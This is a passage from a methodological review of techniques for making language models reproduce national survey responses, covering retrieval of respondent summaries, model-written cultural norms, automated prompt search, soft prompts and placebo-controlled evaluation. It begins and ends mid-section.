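| Gemini 1.5 Flash, India | 60.17 | 57.82 | 60.48 | 62.53 | 67.89 |
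| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Latin America | 41.49 | 41.94 | 47.47 | 44.48 | 47.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Africa | 41.81 | 47.58 | 52.62 | 51.66 | 54.73 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash, average** | 51.13 | 51.49 | 56.53 | 56.55 | 59.77 |

ValuesRAG did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and survey. Its average was 12.2 points above the plain prompt's with GPT-4o mini and 8.6 points above it with Gemini. The demographic description alone provided more than 60 percent of each gain, and the rest of the system added 4.3 and 3.2 points. No prompt gave only the country, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit of demographics came from naming the country.

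The example prompts used by Seo and colleagues are a weak version of self-alignment because their examples were drawn at random, whereas Choenni and Shutova got their best results with examples worded like the test question. Adding the random examples to the demographics made almost no difference on average. With both models, they helped on the European, Chinese and Indian surveys and hurt on the other three.

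The scores are also less impressive when compared with random guessing, which would be right half the time on a two-way score. With the plain prompt, both models scored below 50 percent on the Chinese, Latin American and African surveys, probably because of systematic errors or refusals, as with Mistral's below-chance scores under the anthropological template. Even ValuesRAG scored barely above 50 percent for Latin America with GPT-4o mini, and below 50 percent with Gemini. Always choosing the majority's side of each question would score at least 50 percent on every survey, and probably much higher, but Seo and colleagues don't report that baseline.

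### One summary or ten

Seo and colleagues varied the number of retrieved summaries. The table shows average accuracy over the six surveys and includes the demographic prompt as a starting point.

| Retrieved summaries | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (demographics only) | 57.64 | 56.53 |
| 1 | 60.78 | 58.76 |
| 3 | 61.95 | 59.77 |
| 5 | 61.74 | 59.59 |
| 10 | 60.74 | 59.24 |

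Most of the gain comes with the first summary, but the instruction to reason step by step is added at the same time and may account for some of it. Going from one summary to three leaves the instructions unchanged and adds only about one point. Adding more doesn't help, and Seo and colleagues suggest that the later summaries are less relevant and distract the model. The difference between three and five is too small to matter, so it makes sense to choose three, which takes less computation.

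Another of their tests suggests how much an ideal neighbour could contribute. The model received a summary of the respondent's own answers to 207 WVS questions, without demographics, and predicted the answers to the other 52. GPT-4o mini was right 68.94 percent of the time with this summary and 67.47 percent with a demographic description instead. For Gemini, the figures were 65.83 and 65.05 percent. The 52 questions were chosen at random from each topic, so the summary could draw on answers to closely related questions, which should have made the task easy.

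Oddly, a person's own values beat demographics by at most 1.5 points, while strangers' values added 3 or 4. The two tests used different surveys, and only the test with strangers' values kept the demographics in the prompt, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that some of the gain on the six surveys came from the reasoning instructions, and that a one-paragraph summary loses much of the useful detail. Value personas may avoid this loss because they include a sentence for each answer.

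### Norms that the model writes itself

The added text can also describe a whole country's view of one topic. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, used written cultural norms, which they define as a society's shared beliefs and the behaviour that supports them. Their basic prompt told the model that it was a real person with, for example, an American cultural background, and told it to answer the WVS according to its own values. They then added the norms for the question's topic. The system looks these up by topic, so it needs no similarity search.

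The model writes the norms itself, in one of three ways. It can work from the country and topic alone, from the most common answers to five survey questions on the topic, or from all the answers to those questions ranked by popularity. When it uses survey answers, it first writes one norm for each question and then a general norm that covers all five. For religion in the United States, one specific norm was that most Americans believe in life after death, and the general norm was that core religious beliefs significantly influence how Americans understand the world.

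The test covered 18 countries and the roughly 200 WVS questions that Wang and colleagues hadn't used for writing norms. If $a_i$ is the number of the country's most common answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ is the number of the model's answer, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-r_i)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance. Questions with ten options dominate this score, because the worst possible error on one of them adds 81 to the sum, compared with 9 for a question with four options. The score also ignores how opinion varies within the country.

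The three main models were small Qwen and Llama models that had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Model | Basic prompt | With survey examples | Norms from topic only | Norms from top answers | Norms from ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 60.38 | 61.19 | 61.66 | 61.11 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 62.05 | 64.77 | 65.80 | 64.12 |
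| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 67.21 | 66.40 | 68.24 | 65.94 |

Norms based on top answers beat survey examples by 1.3 points on the smallest model, 3.8 on the Llama model and 1.0 on the largest. The two smaller models did worse with the examples than with the basic prompt. (In the text of *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, the examples are slightly ahead of topic-only norms for R1-Llama-8B, but in its table they are 2.7 points behind.) Abels and colleagues also found that written descriptions of survey answers worked better than the answers themselves, so putting the results into prose has now helped in two studies.

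Compared with the basic prompt, the gains are small. The largest, 2.69 points, removed about 8 percent of the remaining distance, and the smallest about 1 percent. Topic-only norms give the model no new information, so their gain of 0.85 points on the largest model must come from a cue or the extra computation. Survey answers raised the gain to 2.69 points, which suggests that about two thirds of that larger gain depended on real data.

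Ranked answers contain more information than top answers, but norms based on them hardly helped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the extra information. The scoring method may also contribute, because it rewards only the most common answer, so knowing the less common ones can't improve the score. Norms based on ranked answers might do better on a test that scores the whole distribution of answers.

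The quality of the written norms also matters. R1-Qwen-14B scored 68.24 with its own norms but 67.23 with norms written by R1-Qwen-7B, about the same as with plain survey examples. A user with a small model could therefore have a larger one write the norms once and reuse them. Each country needs 13 sets, one per topic.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use norms better than other models, but the evidence is thin. With norms from R1-Qwen-14B, the reasoning version of Llama gained 1.47 points and the ordinary version 1.14. The reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2.69 points and the ordinary version 2.30. The ordinary Qwen model also had the highest final score, 68.86, so a model can benefit from written norms without being a reasoning model.

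### Facts about a culture and opinions within it

ValuesRAG and the written norms both rely on survey answers, which many organisations don't have. These organisations are more likely to have articles about local customs, and retrieval from those articles can work very well for factual questions.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, tested this on the culture of the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan. They collected reference books, online archives and an education ministry knowledge base, and divided the texts into passages of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the system found the 30 most similar passages and used up to three. On multiple-choice questions that required recall of facts, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 76.55 to 96.69 percent. Language models had drafted the questions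 from much the same material, so the system could often find the passage that contained the answer.

A passage cannot settle in the same way whether the man from Fayoum wants a revolution. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions decided by objective facts or rules from those that depend on values or social norms and allow several reasonable answers. An article on Egyptian weddings contains facts relevant to the first kind of question, but little evidence of how Egyptians divide on the second.

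Liu and colleagues have the most relevant evidence on whether such articles improve the match with surveys, although it comes from training rather than retrieval. They had GPT-4 write 200 factual conversations based on paragraphs from Wikipedia pages such as "Culture of Germany", trained Llama 3.1 8B on them, and then tested it with their usual persona prompts and WVS questions. In another version of the training data, two simulated people shared facts about topics such as Kung Pao chicken or a German festival. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics.

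| Training data | Individual accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3162 | 0.6011 |
| Wikipedia-based conversations | 0.3238 | 0.6010 |
| Role-play about cultural facts | 0.3151 | 0.6130 |
| Single mathematics problems | 0.3287 | 0.5902 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.3260 | 0.5818 |
| Simulated social interactions, with the speakers' intentions | 0.3973 | 0.5112 |

The Wikipedia conversations raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and left the distribution unchanged. Training on mathematics did slightly better on both scores, so the small gain in accuracy probably has nothing to do with culture. The social interactions helped far more. A larger Llama model generated them after being given descriptions of each culture based on Hofstede's dimensions and the cultural map, so they may have contained information about values that the Wikipedia pages lacked.

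This suggests that retrieved encyclopedia text wouldn't improve survey match much either. Pages about food, festivals and music rarely include what people think about working mothers or obedient children. Wikipedia was probably also in Llama's original training data, in which case a passage in the prompt would mostly repeat information the model already had.

But two hundred training conversations may be too few to change how a model answers, whereas a passage placed directly before the question is likely to affect the answer. Liu and colleagues also sampled their paragraphs at random, while a retrieval system would look for relevant ones and might find an article that quotes an opinion poll. The experiment tested only one small model, and its five countries, including Germany and Japan, are all well documented. Retrieval could help more with countries that appear less in the model's training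 data.

Another training study gives somewhat more support for using such texts. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that combining WVS data with Wikipedia text made models adapted to different cultures more distinct from one another. Short social scenarios from NormAd had a stronger effect. But more distinct models aren't necessarily more accurate, since exaggerated national stereotypes would also be distinct.

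A direct test would compare the same persona prompt with no passage, with a passage retrieved for the question, and with a passage on the same subject from another country. None of these studies ran that test.

### A biased store, a missing country and unlike neighbours

A search can only return what the store contains, so any bias in the store can reach the prompt. Survey respondents may misreport their views, and Wikipedia reflects the choices of its editors. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the WVS alone may reinforce its biases. A larger store isn't necessarily less biased. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compared a purpose-built knowledge base with web search. The web contained many cultural facts that the knowledge base lacked, and web search improved scores on multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge. But it did poorly on a test of avoiding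 stereotypes, apparently because pages that repeat a stereotype make it look like a fact. Human evaluation didn't show that either method made the models' writing more culturally aware.

The store has little or no data from some countries. Wave 7 of the WVS has no respondents from most of the 34 countries in the Afrobarometer, so for many Africans ValuesRAG had to find neighbours in other countries. The published procedure doesn't require neighbours to come from the same country, and country is just one of many details in each description. Even so, ValuesRAG beat the demographic prompt by 3.9 points on the Afrobarometer with GPT-4o mini, close to its average gain. Either people in similar circumstances in other countries are a reasonable substitute, or much of the gain doesn't depend on information about the country.

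Document searches have a related problem. Popular international pages can outrank local ones because there are so many more of them. *CORAL* (2026) points out that rewording or translating the query can't help when local evidence is missing or globally dominant sources crowd it out. Filtering by country is an easy first remedy, and it also reveals gaps. If the filter returns nothing for Chad, the user at least knows that the store has nothing on Chad.

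The third failure can occur even with a large and unbiased survey, because people with the same demographics often disagree. The best two matches for the Protestant of 63 were a man with progressive politics and a political moderate. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who share the Fayoum man's description would agree with a statement and 40 percent would disagree. Copying the answer of one such neighbour is right with a probability of

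$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

Following the majority of three neighbours raises this only to 0.53. Using 100 neighbours raises it to almost 0.60, the most that demographics can achieve here. So if the survey already contains the question, counting the answers of all 100 candidates works better than reading three of them closely, and it doesn't require a language model.

Someone simulating a population may still prefer to copy a single neighbour, chosen at random for each person. This reproduces the 60 to 40 split, while following the majority of 100 neighbours would give nearly everyone the same answer. Seo and colleagues report only individual accuracy, so it isn't clear which method ValuesRAG resembles.

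Neighbours who share a person's general values may still differ on a specific case. Yao and colleagues collected value questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted which value people put first in a given situation, and that order could reverse from one topic to another. So if a summary mentions both family loyalty and personal freedom, the model can't infer from it which one the person would put first when a daughter wants to move abroad. For such questions, retrieving a neighbour's answer about a similar situation would be better than retrieving a paragraph about the neighbour's values.

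## Letting a program search for the best instruction

In most of the studies so far, people wrote the instruction themselves and compared a few versions at most. In automatic prompt search, a program tries many instructions and keeps the one with the best score. Eren and colleagues used it to bring the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, closer to national survey results. The instructions it found worked better than a line naming the country on four of their five models.

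### One model writes, another answers

The search uses two models. A proposer writes candidate instructions, and the target model, the one the user wants to improve, answers the survey with each of them. Suppose the proposer suggests "Answer as most people in this country would, even where you disagree" (an invented example). For Jordan, the program collects the target model's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map and measures how far they put the model from Jordan's point. It repeats this for every country in the training set $C$ and keeps the instruction with the smallest average distance:

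$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} d(c, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the text of an instruction and $d(c,\theta)$ is the distance for country $c$. The target model's parameters stay the same throughout.

The winning instruction is the same for every country except for the country's name, so it can include few facts specific to Jordan. It could still include a general remark, such as that religion matters more in some societies than in others, but it works mainly as a cue in the sense used earlier.

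Eren and colleagues ran the search with DSPy, software for building programs out of calls to language models. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the software, criticises the usual practice of writing long prompt templates by trial and error and proposes generating them automatically. The software offers about a dozen search methods, called optimisers, and Eren and colleagues tested two.

COPRO repeatedly rewrites an instruction. With the default settings in DSPy, the proposer writes nine variants of a starting instruction, and the target model tries all ten on the training set. The proposer then receives these instructions with their scores, from worst to best, and writes ten more. After a third round, the program keeps the best of the 30. If Eren and colleagues used these defaults and trained on 86 of Tao and colleagues' 107 countries and territories, one search would need $30 \times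 86 \times 10 = 25{,}800$ answers. Eren and colleagues also averaged over several wordings of "average person", which multiplies that number.

MIPROv2 searches more widely. According to DSPy, it first runs training cases through the target model and keeps the successful ones as possible few-shot examples. The proposer then writes several instructions, using some of these examples, summaries of the data and the program being optimised, and a random tip such as "be creative". MIPROv2 tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of cases. After each test, it estimates which combinations look promising and tries one of those next, a method called Bayesian optimisation. A user can also leave out the examples and search over instructions alone.

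The first version of this method comes from Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. They point out that the proposer writes all its instructions before scoring starts, so the scores can help the program choose among them but can't lead to better ones. A poor proposer therefore limits what the search can achieve.

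### Five open models

Eren and colleagues divided the countries into five groups. They ran the search on four groups, tested the winning instruction on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test group once. They did this for every combination of two optimisers, two proposers and five target models, which made 100 searches. One proposer was the very small Llama 3.2 1B, and the other was GPT-OSS 120B, which was also one of the target models.

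The table gives average distances on the cultural map, so smaller is better. The one-line prompt was "You are a citizen of X." The search column shows the best of the four combinations of optimiser and proposer, tested on held-out countries.

| Target model | No country | One line | Best search | Change from one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | 0.973 | 1.021 | +5% |
| Llama 4 16×17B | 2.819 | 2.006 | 0.818 | −59% |
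| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 1.499 | −25% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.369 | −19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 1.364 | −23% |

When the prompt named no country, all five models were close together on the self-expression side of the map, near Western countries, much like the OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues had tested. Naming the country helped every model. The average distance fell from 2.81 to 1.69 with one line and to 1.21 with the best search, so the line alone provided 70 percent of the total improvement.

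The largest gain from searching was on Llama 4, where all four combinations beat the one-line prompt. That prompt had also helped Llama 4 least, removing 29 percent of its distance, compared with 35 to 56 percent for the other models. The wording "You are a citizen of X" may suit Llama 4 badly, in which case another handwritten line might have fixed much of the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction worked better than role-play on three of four models, and this prompt uses role-play. A fairer test would compare the search with the best of several handwritten lines, chosen on the same training countries.

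None of the searches beat the one-line prompt on Llama 3.3. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 had a distance of 0.973, smaller than the best result of every other model except Llama 4. A user of GPT-OSS 120B would therefore have done better by switching to Llama 3.3 with the one-line prompt than by tuning an instruction for GPT-OSS.

### How a search can make things worse

A search can end up with a worse prompt than the one it is meant to improve. COPRO keeps its starting instruction among the candidates, so the winner can't do worse than the start on the training countries. But the best of 30 candidates wins partly by luck, so it may do worse than the start on other countries.

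Suppose all 30 candidate instructions are equally good, and the distance for any one country varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8. Over 86 countries, the average then has a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{86}$, or about 0.09. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the 30 will look better than it is by about two standard errors, or 0.18. This advantage disappears on new countries. So the search can pick an instruction slightly worse than the original, which may be what happened on Llama 3.3. Or the search may have started from an instruction other than the one-line prompt.

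The proposer also matters. On Gemma 3 and the two GPT-OSS models, only MIPROv2 with the large proposer consistently beat the one-line prompt. The other combinations brought small gains or none, and on Llama 3.3 both searches with the small proposer did worse than the one-line prompt. A model with one billion parameters may have trouble writing a good instruction, and giving it more material won't necessarily help. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that a summary of the data could distract a small proposer on a familiar task. Someone who can't run or pay for a strong proposer should probably keep the handwritten one-line prompt.

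But a strong proposer wasn't enough by itself, since COPRO had the same one and gained little on those three models. Unlike COPRO, MIPROv2 could also add examples to the prompt. Eren and colleagues describe the examples as optional and don't make clear whether the winning prompts contained any, so MIPROv2's advantage may come from better instructions, examples, or both. Which one it is matters for new countries, because tuned examples tend to overfit the training data more than tuned instructions do, according to *Optimizers*, DSPy's guide to choosing among the search methods.

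### Jordan and the United States

With GPT-OSS 120B and the strongest search, the model's answers moved 4.289 closer to Jordan's survey position but only 0.142 closer to that of the United States. These figures compare the tuned prompt with one that named no country, so they include the effect of naming the country. That effect probably accounts for most of Jordan's gain, because in the test by Tao and colleagues, a one-line prompt alone brought GPT-4o 3.74 closer to Jordan. The figures also don't separate results for countries in the training set from those for held-out countries.

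The search may favour countries like Jordan because it minimises an average, so improving one distant country by 1.0 counts as much as improving ten nearby countries by 0.1 each. The average can also improve when some countries get worse. If an instruction brings three countries 1.0 closer and moves two others 0.5 further away, the average across the five improves by 0.4. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that some tuned prompts helped many countries but worsened the match for particular countries or regions. A user who cares about one country should look at that country's held-out distance rather than the average. A user who cares about all of them could change the score, for example by penalising an instruction for every country that ends up further away than with the one-line prompt.

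### What the winning instructions contained

Eren and colleagues don't print the winning instructions, so readers can't tell whether these resembled the anthropological template, asked for a prediction, or told the model to ignore its own opinions. This is a pity, because a readable instruction is one of the main attractions of the method. If several independent searches had produced instructions that mentioned class and kinship, that would be evidence for the ethnographic approach.

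The winning instructions probably didn't work by having the model write out its reasoning first, because the questions asked for a single number or option without reasons, and Eren and colleagues kept this format fixed during the search. The instructions could still have listed things to consider, and the GPT-OSS models can reason internally before they answer.

Some of the gain may be unrelated to culture. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA, a newer DSPy optimiser, on mathematics problems and found that it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. Part of the improvement came from instructions about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. In a survey, an instruction that makes the model use the scale correctly could also raise the score without making the model represent Jordan more accurately.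 Publishing the instructions and the share of unreadable answers would help show whether this happened.

### Searching and testing on the same ten questions

The search was tested on new countries but with the same questions. It could have produced an instruction saying that people in many countries attach more importance to God and national pride than the model's default answers suggest. Such an instruction would also help in a held-out country, because the same two questions are asked there, but it might not help with questions about courts, taxes or working mothers. A search should therefore use questions from several topics and be tested on new questions as well as new countries.

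The map adds to the problem because errors on different questions can cancel out. This happens only by accident with a handwritten prompt, but a search keeps whichever of many prompts lands nearest to the right points, even if it does so because its errors cancel out. A score that compared all ten answers separately would prevent this. Eren and colleagues also tested only English prompts and short answers, and warn that the results may not carry over to other languages or longer conversations.

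Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, used different surveys for the search and the test. They searched for lists of numbers instead of words. A model turns all text into such lists before processing it, so a program with access to the model's internals can insert lists that correspond to no readable text, called a soft prompt. They tuned a separate soft prompt for each of four countries (Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India) on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their program kept seven candidates at a time, mixed and altered them, and selected the best for up to 50 generations.

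The search used the average error on the six dimensions of Hofstede's questionnaire as its score. The error fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and country, including a drop from 37.1 to 7.7 points for Saudi Arabia on Llama 3.2 3B. On the WVS, which the search hadn't used, the results were mixed. Prompts with handwritten cultural examples had a smaller error than the soft prompts in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia. The soft prompts did better in 12 of 16 on a score for ranking, but that score rests on so few numbers that Masoud and colleagues call it only indicative. The gains on the cultural map could also be less consistent on a survey that wasn't used for tuning.

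Masoud and colleagues also tried 15 settings of the search with China as the target. One had the lowest Hofstede error and tied for the lowest WVS error. But when three language models compared its written replies with those of the untuned model, it scored 10 out of 100, where 50 means equal quality. The other 14 settings scored between 62 and 80. Nobody can read a soft prompt to check what went wrong, but the mismatch may have arisen because they counted unreadable survey answers as the neutral option, so a soft prompt that damaged the model's writing could still get a respectable survey score.

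### The cost of a search

A soft prompt took almost 24 hours on average to tune on one high-end graphics card, for a single model and country. A search for written instructions needs no access to the model's internals, but according to DSPy, one run of MIPROv2 can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls. The user pays this once and can reuse the saved result for any number of questions. The expense would make sense for a company that sends millions of requests to the same model, but hardly for a student who wants to simulate one survey.

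GEPA might make better use of the money. COPRO and MIPROv2 use only the instructions' scores. GEPA also gives the proposer written feedback, as DSPy's *GEPA in depth* explains, so the program could report that the answers for Jordan put too little weight on religion. Testing on other questions would then be even more important, because this feedback reveals the survey results to the proposer. Eren and colleagues did not test GEPA, and according to the mathematics study, a gain from one search doesn't show that a second search would find an equally good instruction.

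## Checking whether a better score is a real improvement

A search program keeps whichever instruction scores best, and a researcher who tries ten prompts by hand and publishes the best one does much the same. Either way, the better score can hide several problems, each of which needs its own check. Irrelevant text might have raised the score just as much. The simulated people may all have started giving the same answer, some countries or groups may match worse than before, and the gain may disappear outside the survey.

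### Does irrelevant text work as well?

In a drug trial, some patients receive a placebo so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effect of being treated at all. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, applied this idea to prompts that described an imaginary person by a single detail. Some details pointed to a country, such as living in Morocco, being called Youssef, liking tagine or using a local word for a relative. The placebos were an illness, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet or a house number.

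They wrote 30 details of each kind, put each into five wordings, and combined them with 50 questions from each of four test sets, which gave 270,000 answers per model. Two test sets covered etiquette and inferences that depend on culture, and the other two covered science and everyday ethics. A model that understands the details should change its answers most when a cultural detail is added to a cultural question, and hardly at all when a house number is added to a chemistry question. Only GPT-4 behaved this way. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 changed their answers about as much for the placebos as for the cultural details.

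All four models are now old. The result is also weaker evidence against cultural prompting than it seems, because the experiment measured how much the answers varied, not whether they became more accurate. Naming a country and naming a planet could change the same number of answers, even if only the country made them more accurate. Some placebos also carry information, since a favourite programming language suggests education and perhaps an age range. Mukherjee and colleagues say in the published abstract that some of the supposedly neutral test sets contain culturally sensitive questions, and they limit their doubts to models that arbitrary cues can easily sway.

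In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in which GPT-4o and Claude rated how offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale. Adding a real annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education moved GPT-4o's ratings by 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.21. A placebo prompt giving a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoys also moved the ratings substantially, in some cases by more than the demographics did.

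But the placebo shifts followed no pattern, as no star sign or colour stood out, while the demographic shifts depended on the person. Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 points for annotators aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic prompts have a systematic effect and placebos don't. However, they ran each experiment only once, with the services' default settings, which probably add some randomness. Sending the unchanged prompt a second time would have shown how much of both shifts was chance.

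A test on a newer model is more encouraging. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated respondents to American political surveys with Qwen3.8-27B. They added each person's interest in politics, values and views on particular issues to a demographic profile, then compared the correlations between the simulated answers with those among real people's answers. The error was 1.68, while the error between two samples of real people was 1.10. When they replaced the added traits with hobbies and daily routines, the error rose to 2.10, so the content of the added text mattered.

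The placebo may still have reduced the error. The demographic profile alone had an error of about 2.5 when its answers were as consistent as people's. This figure and the placebo's come from slightly different settings, but they suggest irrelevant details may account for part of the improvement, perhaps simply by making the simulated people less alike. The test also covered only the United States, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes a cultural detail about Egypt from an irrelevant one.

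*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a useful principle for such tests: irrelevant attributes should not affect a model's performance, and relevant ones should affect it in a fitting way. For survey match, this means comparing distances to the human answers instead of counting changed answers. If $d_{\text{placebo}}$ and $d_{\text{culture}}$ are the distances with each text, the gain that belongs to the cultural content is

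$$G = d_{\text{placebo}} - d_{\text{culture}}.$$

Suppose a line naming Egypt gives a distance of 0.34, a longer cultural prompt lowers it to 0.28, and a placebo of the same length lowers it to 0.31. Half of the gain is then unrelated to culture. The placebo should keep the line naming the country and match the form of the added text, for example:

| Addition | Possible placebo |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | House number, star sign and favourite colour |
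| Ethnographic template | Seven general remarks about another subject, with the same order to reason |
| Survey examples | Another country's percentages on the same questions |
| Retrieved summaries | Summaries of three respondents drawn at random from other countries |

### Do the answers still vary?

A prompt can improve the match by moving every simulated person towards the most common answer or the middle of the scale. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, propose a simple way to detect this. They first use the soft score to compare each persona's answer with the human answer. They then use the same score to compare personas with each other:

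$$D = 100\,\bigl(1 - \text{mean}\,S(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the soft score between the answers that two personas from different countries give to the same question. If every persona gives the same answer, the diversity $D$ is zero.

Six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters answered 31 WVS questions, using personas based on 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. Each model answered before and after training on the answers of other respondents. Training raised the match with the human answers by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but every model's answers became less varied.

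| Measure | Real people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between personas | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Share choosing the most common human answer | 50.0% | 38.5–41.6% | 45.8–57.7% |
| Different options used per question | 3.61 | 2.06–2.66 | 1.06–1.71 |

After training, some models gave the same answer for almost everyone. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of real respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a cautious choice close to most human answers, but "somewhat" would have earned a higher soft score, so the models seem to have collapsed onto an answer that wasn't the best one.

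This experiment compared training against using persona prompts alone, so it doesn't show that a longer prompt reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training concentrates cultural information in a small set of the model's internal units. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it may not have this effect. But the models were already less varied than people before training, and anyone can calculate $D$ for two competing prompts.

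The human score of 37.9 includes ordinary disagreement between individuals. On the earlier four-point question, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose options 1 to 4. Two people drawn at random are on average 1.08 steps apart, which gives a diversity of 36, even if they come from two countries with identical opinions. A researcher should therefore also calculate $D$ for pairs from the same country and subtract it from the score for pairs from different countries. The result indicates how much the countries differ.

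Greater variation between countries is an improvement only if it matches the real differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that every model estimated smaller differences between societies than the survey had measured. Prompts in the local language removed between 22 and 69 percent of the shortfall. But in a separate test with four societies and four languages, the extra variation followed the real differences more closely in only two of four models.

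A country can also contain more than one culture. Cultural consensus theory, which comes from anthropology, provides a way to find out whether members of a group share one set of answers. In its simplest form, each person gives the shared answer with a certain probability and otherwise guesses. If these probabilities are $c_i$ and $c_j$ for two people, their expected agreement, after a correction for lucky guesses, is

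$$A_{ij} = c_i\,c_j.$$

Two people with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 should therefore agree at a rate of 0.40 beyond chance. A researcher observes only who agrees with whom, and from this infers the shared answers and how closely each person follows them. If no single set of answers fits the pattern, the group may contain several cultures or have no consensus on the subject. For instance, Egyptians might share one view of religion but split into two groups over political change. A simulation that treated them as a single group on both subjects would be wrong even if its averages were right.

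In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to the WVS in ten countries and 12 subject areas. The models often got the structure wrong, either because their answers formed no coherent consensus or because they agreed far too much. Simply maximising diversity would correct the excessive agreement but make the lack of consensus worse.

### Stereotypes and random variety

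Critics also object that persona prompts bring out stereotypes. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, note that studies of demographic prompting often find the answers stereotyped and biased. Bang and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) among those who found that simulated samples flatten or caricature groups, and their own survey tests show this too. They gave three models only the demographics, party and ideology of real Americans. The table compares the models' answers with those of the real respondents, where a value of 1 would mean no difference.

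| Measure, relative to real people | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The simulated Americans followed their party on almost everything, which real Americans often don't do. The most advanced model did worst, but it answered all of a person's questions in one request, which may have made its answers more consistent. Describing an Egyptian persona as devout could similarly lead the model to base his answers on religion even when the questions are about taxes or courts.

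In reply to the charge of stereotyping, Pandey and colleagues point out that prompt wording and the difficulty of generating an answer can also produce poor results. A stereotyped answer may therefore reflect the task as well as what the model has learned. The researchers instead use an inverse form of demographic prompting, which tests whether a model can distinguish between groups.

A better method can restore the spread of answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* did so by pooling value personas and adjusting the temperature. This helps a user who needs the right percentages, but a higher temperature makes each simulated person's answers more random. The population then looks varied, but its members may contradict themselves when asked the same question twice.

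Bang and colleagues tested for this. Real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases. Simulated people on Qwen switched in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases under the usual remedies, including higher temperatures, backstories and instructions to be less stereotypical. Two rounds of a survey simulated this way would show opinion changes that never happened.

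The paper's own method gives each persona stable differences from others in the same party. For example, a persona might be noticeably more liberal on climate than most people who share its general politics. The method also makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published survey results. On Qwen, its personas changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the human rate. On GPT-6.1-Sol, the method clearly reduced the error in correlations when the adjustment used only overall survey results (2.47 compared with 3.91). It did worse than the alternatives when the adjustment used each party's results (2.22 compared with 1.91).

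The method is not ready for use across countries, because it requires knowing the main political division and the direction in which individuals depart from it. But researchers can easily copy the test by asking each simulated Egyptian the same questions twice, in separate conversations, and counting how often the answers change sides. Value personas and retrieved neighbours should pass this test before anyone claims that they reproduce a population.

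### Who ends up worse off?

When Tao and colleagues named the country in GPT-4o's prompt, the average distance fell, yet 31 of the 107 countries and territories ended up further from their survey results. A study should therefore list every country and group under both prompts. For group $g$, the change in distance is

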